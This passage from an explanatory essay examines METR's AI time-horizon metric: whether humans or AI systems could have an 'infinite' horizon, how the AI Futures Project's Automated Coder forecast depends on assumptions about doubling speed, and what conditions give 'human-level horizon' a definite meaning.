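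A third reply is that the argument, unlike evidence that AI is already making AI research faster, gives no reason to expect acceleration soon. It assumes that AGI will arrive and deduces that the trend must speed up beforehand, so someone who expects AGI in 2100 can accept every step. It could even justify a later forecast, because a person who thought a one-month horizon was enough for AGI, and then became convinced that AGI needs an infinite one, would have added a requirement.

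### How forecasters use the idea

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, builds this reasoning into its forecasts. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) describes a model that starts from METR's trend and predicts when AI will become an "Automated Coder", able to replace the entire coding staff of an AGI project. The forecasters have to guess what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. They also assume that successive doublings of the horizon get easier, because AI systems will eventually outperform humans "at all horizon lengths" and the trend should therefore go to infinity. They acknowledge that this is confusing and depends on how one interprets a horizon, and they let users choose steady or slowing growth instead.

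Their reason doesn't quite support their conclusion. "Outperforming humans at all lengths" compares two success rates, as does the crossing point of the two curves, but a horizon depends on only one. An AI system with twice the odds of success of METR's baseliners at every task length would outperform them everywhere, but its 50% horizon would be only 5.8 hours. With ten times the odds, its horizon would be about 109 hours. Outperforming people at every length implies an infinite horizon only if people themselves succeed at least half the time at every length.

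The forecasters could answer that they have stronger people in mind than METR's baseliners. A specialist who has no deadline and can start again after a mistake might well complete more than half of feasible software projects of any length. That may be true, but METR has no measurements of human success on projects that take months or years. Lewis notes that the group is willing to extrapolate the 80% horizon to between about 3 and 125 years, far beyond the longest tasks in METR's older suites, which take 30 hours.

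A small change in this assumption makes a big difference to the forecast. In a simplified version, the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the recent pace that METR reported in November, and each later doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before:

| Each doubling is shorter by | Time until the horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3 years |
| 5% | 6 years |
| 1% | 30 years |
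| 0% | never |

The group's own model is more complicated, but it is sensitive in the same way. In its January note, METR points out that the parameter for how fast doublings get easier or harder can move the predicted arrival of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to set it. The debate over whether people have an infinite horizon therefore matters for forecasts, because it affects which values of this parameter a forecaster finds reasonable.

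### Long because repetitive, or long because difficult

People disagree partly because they picture different kinds of long task. Some tasks take a long time because they have many easy steps, and others because most people don't know how to do them and have to search for an answer.

Suppose two jobs each take 40 hours. The first is to reconcile 2,400 ledger entries at a minute each. Every entry depends on the running balance, so several people can't split up the work. In this example, a typical worker leaves an uncorrected mistake in 0.02% of entries, and a single mistake spoils the result. The second job is to find out why a program crashes about once a month, when the cause is an interaction that few engineers would think of. Here, a typical engineer is assumed to have a 25% chance of finding the cause, and the best engineer a 95% chance.

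| Who does the work | Ledger | Crash |
|---|---|---|
| Typical worker | 62% | 25% |
| Best worker (half as many ledger mistakes) | 79% | 95% |
| Typical worker, plus a checker who catches 60% of mistakes | 83% | 25% |

Checking helps more than skill on the ledger, where the typical worker's success rate is already above 50%. That worker's horizon for ledger work is about 58 hours, and it doubles whenever the error rate halves. Checking doesn't help with the crash, and success depends entirely on who is working. The horizon can't be calculated the same way for the crash, because a harder bug isn't simply a longer series of the same steps.

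Whether an AI system could have an infinite horizon also depends on why tasks are long. If they are long because they are difficult, a system that can find every idea experts can might have a success curve that never drops below 50%. If they are long because they are repetitive, even a brilliant system has a finite horizon unless it can catch nearly all its mistakes. People who expect an infinite horizon tend to have the first kind of task in mind, while the reply about unrecoverable errors applies to the second.

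Tasks in METR's suite differ in both the number of steps and the knowledge they require. The eight-hour backtesting task requires many more steps and much more knowledge than a 3-second question about file names. Rein described attacking a modified MD5 algorithm as a task that depends more on expertise than on the number of actions. If METR made its suite longer mainly by adding steps, patient workers could look better on long tasks without having become more skilled. If it added harder problems, the human horizon could fall even with the same workers.

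### When the phrase has a definite meaning

Kwa and colleagues accept that one could in theory measure the horizon of a person or a group, though they warn of both theoretical and practical difficulties. They also stress that any horizon depends on the kind of work, the choice of tasks and the skill and background knowledge of the people who set the times. "Human-level horizon" therefore has a definite meaning only when several things are clear:

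- who set the task lengths, and that the people taking the test were a separate group;
- who took the test, whether they worked alone or as a team, how many hours they had and what they were paid for;
- which tasks they attempted, including tasks that nobody finished, and whether long tasks in the set are mainly repetitive or mainly difficult;
- which success rate counts, such as 50% or 80%.

Tasks that nobody finished need a length from another source, such as an expert's estimate, or the analyst can report them separately. The results also have to show that people's success falls as tasks get longer and crosses the chosen rate within the range of task lengths tested.

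With those details, the claim describes an ordinary measurement. For example, one could claim that software engineers with five years' experience, working alone with an 80-hour budget and paid mainly for finishing, complete half of the tasks that typically take similar engineers 12 hours. Another group could repeat the experiment and get a different number, and an AI system could attempt the same tasks.

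If people completed more than half of the longest tasks in the test, the results would give only a lower bound on their 50% horizon. A group that completes 70% of 30-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of more than 30 hours, and only longer tasks could show whether it has a limit.
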